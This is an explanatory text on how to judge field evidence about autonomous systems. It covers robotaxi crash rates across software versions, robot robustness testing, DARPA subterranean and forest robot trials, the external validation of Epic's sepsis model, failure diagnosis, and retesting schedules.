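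Reconstructions of fatal crashes address deaths directly. Waymo simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Using these results to predict future deaths assumes that the simulation is accurate and that future fatal crashes will resemble past ones. The second assumption is weaker, because crashes caused by people do not include mistakes that only a machine would make. For example, in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian after another vehicle knocked her into its path. Reconstructions can therefore show that a car avoids many familiar kinds of fatal crash, but they cannot give its overall death rate.

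### What a software update does to old miles

A robotaxi company keeps changing its software, so its total mileage comes from many versions. Suppose a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death, installs a new version and drives another 5 million. The upper bound on the new version's death rate depends on how much weight the old miles are given.

| Weight given to the old miles | Miles counted | Upper bound, deaths per 100 million miles |
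|---|---|---|
| Full | 280 million | 1.1 |
| Half | 142.5 million | 2.1 |
| None | 5 million | 60 |

The crash record cannot determine how much weight to give miles driven before a system update, so engineers have to judge it from what they changed. Those miles remain useful after a correction to a street map, but much less so after a rewrite of the program that detects pedestrians.

Waymo combines the data from all versions of its driving system. It argues that splitting the data would make the estimates less precise, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that safety researchers commonly pool different makers' versions of a technology such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the fleet's overall effect so far, but it can hide a bad update. If a fleet has 0.6 injury crashes per million miles over 250 million miles, and a new version has 1.2 per million over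 the next 20 million, the overall rate rises only from 0.60 to 0.64.

If Waymo separated its crash data by software version, frequent events such as injury crashes would quickly reveal a change in safety. Its cars drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, raising their total from 170.7 million to 271.3 million. At current crash rates, detecting a doubling in injury crashes would take roughly 14 million miles with a new version, or less than a month of driving. Detecting a doubling in serious-injury crashes would take more than 800 million miles, or about four years. Waymo tests each version against its own safety criteria before release. It could also install each update on a randomly chosen half of its cars first and compare injury crashes between the two halves.

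## What field results show about robustness

Waymo's crash record comes from surface streets in cities with little snow, so it can't show how well the cars would drive in a Minneapolis winter. Most field results have a similar limit, because the system may later encounter conditions that the test did not include. Whether it still works then depends on its robustness, which is how well it keeps performing under a stated range of changes.

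### The parts of a robustness claim

The claim that a robot is "robust" can be tested only if it specifies which conditions change, over what range, how performance is measured and how large a drop the tester will tolerate. For the restaurant robot, the claim could read: "With up to 60 guests in the room and the lights as low as 50 lux, the share of deliveries without an intervention stays within five percentage points of the share in an empty, fully lit room."

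Norton and Flynn (2024), in *Towards Using Multiple Iterated, Reproduced, and Replicated Experiments with Robots (MIRRER)*, offer a useful checklist of changes in the data a robot receives, the objects it handles, the task and the environment. Results can also differ between individual robots. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers 9,834 attempts by a fleet of 96 robots, two robots succeeded in most of their attempts and two others failed in most of theirs, so a test of one robot may be a poor guide to the fleet.

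A drop in performance in the field should also be compared with a baseline from the same site. Norton and Flynn cite an experiment whose results differed by 20% between two laboratories that had tried to run it identically. If a new robot does worse in a customer's kitchen than in the laboratory, the team should therefore test last year's robot in that kitchen too. If both robots' scores fall by 15 points, the kitchen is probably just harder, but if only the new robot's score falls, it is less robust than its predecessor.

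### Four conclusions from a field test

A field test may support four different conclusions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Conclusion | What it needs | Restaurant robot |
|---|---|---|
| A failure exists | One well-documented case | It once drove into a glass door |
| A rate holds within the sampled conditions | Enough trials, fairly drawn from those conditions, with every attempt counted | It completes about 92% of deliveries in this restaurant |
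| A result carries over to a new place | A test there, or a rate for each relevant condition, the new mix of conditions and good reason to think that nothing else differs | It will complete about 85% in a branch with a terrace |
| The system is safe in the worst case | A limit that holds under all permitted conditions | It can never hit a guest at more than 0.8 metres per second |

Field data alone cannot establish safety in the worst case, because a test samples only the conditions that happened to occur. If ten conditions can each take three values, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. A team that tested every combination would still miss an eleventh condition that nobody had thought of. Even a record with no failures only puts an upper bound on the failure rate, such as the rate of fatal crashes in automated cars.

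A worst-case claim therefore needs an argument about how the machine works. If a separate device brakes the wheels whenever they turn too fast, the robot stays below 0.8 metres per second whatever its navigation software does. This assumes that the device works and the wheels grip the floor. Field trials can test those assumptions, for example by revealing a wet ramp where the robot slides.

### Carrying a rate over to new conditions

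Suppose a delivery robot succeeds in 95% of trips on dry pavements and 70% on wet ones. A team can predict its overall rate somewhere else by weighting these two rates, as in the earlier example of flats and houses. If 90% of the test trips were dry, the test reports

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%

In a city where half of the trips are wet, the same robot would achieve

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%

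The robot has not become worse. The original test simply contained few wet trips.

Now suppose a tenth of the trips will be on snow, which the team never tested, and the rest will be half wet and half dry. The robot might fail on all of the snowy trips or succeed on all of them, so its overall rate lies between

0.9 × 82.5% + 0.1 × 0% ≈ 74%

and

0.9 × 82.5% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 84%

More trips in sun or rain cannot narrow this range. The company has to test the robot on snow or keep it indoors when it snows.

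The calculation also needs enough trials in the condition that will become more common. With 200 test trips, 20 of them wet, a wet success rate of 70% has a 95% interval of 48% to 85%, so the predicted success rate for the half-wet city ranges from about 72% to 90%, even if the dry rate is known exactly. If the team had made 100 of the 200 trips in the wet, the range would be about 78% to 87%. A team that knows where it will sell its robot should therefore test more often in conditions that are rare at the test site but common where the robot will be used.

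Finally, the calculation assumes that "wet" means the same thing in both places. If the test site had drizzle and the new city has flooded kerbs, the 70% figure does not apply.

### One hour in an unknown cavern

In September 2021, eight teams brought walking, driving and flying robots to a cavern in Kentucky for the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge. DARPA, the US defence research agency, spent three years and $82 million on the competition, according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari et al., 2022). None of the teams had seen the underground course, where DARPA had hidden 40 objects, including backpacks, phones and mannequins that represented survivors.

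In the deciding run, each team had 60 minutes and earned a point for every object it identified correctly and located to within 5 metres of its true position. Each team could make only 45 reports, which discouraged guessing. One person supervised the robots remotely, and the rest of the crew could handle them only in a staging area, according to *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022).

CERBERUS and the Australian team CSIRO Data61 both scored 23 points, and CERBERUS won because it had found its last object earlier. The run showed that a team of robots with one supervisor could find more than half of the 40 objects in an unfamiliar cavern. It was much weaker evidence of how often they would do so. The results for each object were not independent, because a robot that breaks down near the entrance misses everything beyond that point. Since the top two teams tied, a second run could easily have changed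 the winner.

The results of another team, CoSTAR, show how misleading one run can be. In a 30-minute preliminary run, its robots earned 11 points, 55% of the maximum. In the deciding run, devices in the robots' locomotion systems failed, and the team covered less ground and scored poorly. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), the team's own account, attributes this to insufficient hardware integration while pandemic rules kept the team away from its laboratory and robots. The preliminary run is better evidence of how well the navigation software worked, but a rescue service would have to count both runs.

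The scores also reflect human work. Team MARBLE scored 18 points, but its supervisor intervened manually five times and identified seven of the objects from the robots' video, according to *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023). *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) describes 16 missions that CSIRO Data61 later ran under recreated competition conditions to compare human-robot teams with fully autonomous robots. Repeated missions like these give a much better estimate of the supervisor's contribution than a single hour-long run in the competition cavern.

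### Sixteen missions in three countries' forests

Researchers can count more failures in a longer deployment, but the system often changes during that time. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 missions between May 2023 and July 2024 in which a four-legged robot walked through forests to map and measure trees. A safety operator followed with a remote control. The researchers counted all of the operator's commands within ten seconds as one intervention. The missions add up to 67 interventions in 4.1 km.

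| Campaign | Ground | Missions | Distance | Interventions | Per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, May 2023 | Mostly flat, little undergrowth, some bog | 5 | 1,751 m | 26 | 15 |
| Wytham Woods, England, October 2023 | Sloping, little undergrowth | 1 | 215 m | 2 | 9 |
| Forest of Dean, England, February 2024 | Flat, few leaves | 1 | 665 m | 8 | 12 |
| Wytham Woods, June 2024 | Undergrowth about 50 cm high | 5 | 761 m | 23 | 30 |
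| Switzerland, July 2024 | Gentle slope, some undergrowth | 4 | 728 m | 8 | 11 |

The robot needed help two to three times as often per kilometre in Wytham Woods in June as elsewhere. Undergrowth is a likely cause, but the table doesn't isolate its effect, because over the five campaigns the team also switched to a newer robot and changed its laser scanner, its positioning software and the program that moved its legs. Mattamala and colleagues acknowledge that these changes make it difficult to claim specific achievements. Overall, they found that the robot walked more than 80% of the distance without help.

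The sites were also easier than forests in general. The team could not reuse its first Wytham plot in June because the undergrowth had grown to about a metre. In Switzerland, much of the forest was too dense for the robot, so the researchers chose a clearer plot. The results therefore apply to plots that people had already judged passable, and they do not show how many of a forester's plots the robot could enter.

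Results varied a lot even within one forest. The first Swiss mission needed seven interventions, while the three missions the next day needed one in total. Most interventions lasted less than 20 seconds, but in Finland the robot sank into a bog and stayed there until the team ended the mission. Teams should report such failures separately, because a forester can tolerate many short corrections but may have to carry a stuck 50 kg robot out of the forest.

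### Epic's sepsis model at new hospitals

Medical software provides some of the clearest evidence of results that failed to carry over to the field. The software company Epic built a sepsis prediction program using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three US health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63.

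The new hospital was probably not the only reason for the loss. One of the researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, while his team had used a clinical definition. Some of the gap may come from this difference. Separating the two causes would require applying both definitions at both places. Later studies make it unlikely that Michigan was an exception. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an average AUC of 0.65, with differences between hospitals far larger than chance would produce.

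Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients, so easier patients can't explain the improvement.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
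|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because the patient had no early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The thresholds show why a hospital should not copy another's settings. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. It has to lower the threshold to 14 to reach 60%. The last row also matters because the study left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, since the program could not make a reliable prediction for them. If Michigan counted these patients as missed, the program would catch about 0.6 × 70% = 42% of all Michigan's sepsis cases.

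The new version did better where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department. But the study does not give separate results for emergency and ward patients, so a hospital has to run its own test and can't predict its result from that finding, as it might with the wet and dry pavements. All four health systems had also adjusted the program with their own records before using it, so the study can't show how well an unadjusted copy would work.

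The choice of measure can change the result even within one hospital. At Emory, the sepsis prediction program, which produces a new score every 15 minutes, had an AUC of 0.90 when researchers judged each hospital stay as a whole. The AUC was 0.76 when they judged every score separately by whether sepsis followed at any time during the stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many studies of such programs use the per-stay approach. The per-stay figure suits a hospital that wants a watchlist of patients, but nurses who must respond to each alert need the per-score figure.

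By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still had the original.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

Engineers can use field logs to identify possible causes of a failure. On one mission on Mount Etna, for example, a walking robot needed help twice because it misjudged fine ash, once because it overestimated a gap between two obstacles, and once because it took a wrong turn (*Large-Scale Autonomous Gas Monitoring for Volcanic Environments* (2026)). To confirm a suspected cause, they have to recreate the failure and vary one condition at a time.

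Engineers should first repeat a failed case without changing anything. In one set of simulations in *RoboVAST* (2026), 5,409 of 31,450 navigation runs failed, and about two thirds of those failures came from set-ups that succeeded in other runs. If engineers change the lighting and the next run succeeds, the change may not be the reason.

Suppose a robot often fails to pick up a glass in a dim office. Repeated trials with two objects and two levels of light might give these success rates:

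| | Bright | Dim |
|---|---|---|
| Mug | 95% | 90% |
| Glass | 90% | 45% |

If the engineers start with the mug in bright light and change either the lighting or the object, the success rate falls by only five points, and they may conclude that neither matters much. If they start from the failed case, where both have changed, they find that switching on the light or replacing the glass restores the rate to 90%. They should therefore work backwards from the failed case and also test both changes together.

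Engineers can vary the system in the same way. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) added one component at a time to a robot and repeated the same tasks. A component that corrected the position of the robot's base turned 15 failures into successes. Eleven had been navigation or positioning failures, which the component was designed to fix, but the other four had been failures to handle an object.

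### A controlled change in the middle of a task

In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used simulation to study a common problem in homes and restaurants, where someone moves an object while the robot is reaching for it. They ran each of 8,000 cases twice. Both runs had the same task and starting position, and the robot moved identically until its gripper came near the object. Then one thing changed in one run, while the other continued undisturbed. Because the runs were identical up to that point, the difference in success measures the effect of the change.

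The household policy π0.5, which Physical Intelligence had tested in three real homes, completed 79.7% of the undisturbed runs and 65.7% of the disturbed ones. The size of the drop depended on what changed.

| Change during the task | Effect on π0.5's success rate |
|---|---|
| The object or its destination moves | −24.2 points |
| The camera shifts or its images become noisy | −23.1 points |
| The lighting, colours or surrounding objects change | −4.2 points |
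| An obstacle appears | −4.2 points |

All 14 policies in the study did worse after a change, with success rates falling by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. SmolVLA lost the fewest points, but it had completed only 26.1% of the tasks before, and it failed more than half of those after a change. MolmoAct2 lost 13.4 points, but only about a fifth of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Researchers who report a tolerated loss should therefore specify whether they mean percentage points or a share of the original successes. Averages can also hide severe failures under particular changes, as with Fast-WAM, which lost 18 points overall but fell from 43.4% to 0.3% when the images were noisy.

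The drop after a camera shift may occur because the policy cannot work from the new angle or because it cannot cope with a change halfway through. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues also ran the 1,000 camera cases with the new angle from the start.

| Policy | Original angle | New angle from the start | New angle halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
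| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

For π0.5 and X-VLA, the new angle itself explains most of the drop in performance. They did slightly better when the camera moved halfway through the task, probably because they had already made progress from the familiar angle. Engineers should therefore begin by training them on more camera positions. The timing still mattered in 84 cases across the three policies, where the policy succeeded from either angle but failed when the angle changed during the task.

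The researchers also tested a program that repaired noisy images before they reached X-VLA. The model's success rate after the onset of noise rose from 40.7% to 47.7%, while its rate without added noise barely changed. Noise had originally lowered the success rate by 26 points, so the repair recovered about a quarter of the loss, and the rest remains unexplained.

The 65.7% does not predict performance in a home, because the benchmark deliberately introduced a change in half its runs and gave all eight types of change equal weight. If someone moved the object or its destination in one task out of 20 and nothing else changed, π0.5's expected success rate would be about 79.7% − 0.05 × 24.2 = 78.5%. A real robot would also face slipping grips and several changes at once. Engineers who find a likely cause of failure in simulation still need to test the fix in new field trials.

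### Change over time and retesting

Conditions also change at a site that a team has already tested. *One year in a forest* (2026) evaluated navigation methods on more than 64 km of recordings made over twelve months in a subarctic forest. Methods that used cameras or radar often failed to locate the robot when their stored map came from a different season. It was hard to tell how much of a drop in performance came from the season and how much from the quality of the software. The paper recommends that researchers always include a simple baseline that tracks movement with the robot's internal sensors, and that they report how often each method fails.

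Field tests in winter can reveal problems that a summer test would miss. *Toward Teach and Repeat Across Seasonal Deep Snow Accumulation* (2025) tested robots that learn a route from one guided drive and then repeat it. Over the winter, snowbanks formed where there had been none in November. On one route, a robot drove the whole way by itself only when it used radar and had learned the route during the same visit. The robot's battery also ran out and corrupted the records of the laser-scanner tests, so the results don't allow a fair comparison of the two sensors. In *FoMo* (2026), a camera produced a blank white image at below −20 °C, probably because the cold had disabled its exposure control.

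Users can also change their behavior. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small. Still, a hospital can't rely on its routine records alone to check such a program. It should also have doctors review a random sample of cases without seeing the alerts.

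A team should retest whenever the system, the site or the users change noticeably, and also on a fixed schedule to catch gradual changes. For example, if a restaurant robot completed 95% of its deliveries in the original trial, the owner could check 40 randomly chosen deliveries each month and raise an alarm if five or more failed.

| Robot's true success rate | Chance of an alarm in one month | Chance of an alarm within two months |
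|---|---|---|
| Still 95% | 5% | 9% |
| Down to 85% | 74% | 93% |

Even if nothing changes, there is a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The first alarm should therefore lead to a larger test, unless one of the failures was dangerous.

Automation can reduce the labor of retesting. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a robot station that ran about 850 trials in 24 hours with only three human interventions. In a sample of 50 trials, the station recorded three failures as successes. It also repeated any trial in which a motor failed, so a team studying breakdowns would have to count those separately. Such a station can test every software update overnight, but it can't detect changes in a customer's kitchen.

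Software that monitors the robot during use can fill part of that gap. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes monitors that check for erratic movements and a lack of progress without needing examples of earlier failures. If warnings become more frequent, a team can retest before the next scheduled date. The monthly sample is still necessary because the monitors may miss a robot that smoothly delivers soup to the wrong table.
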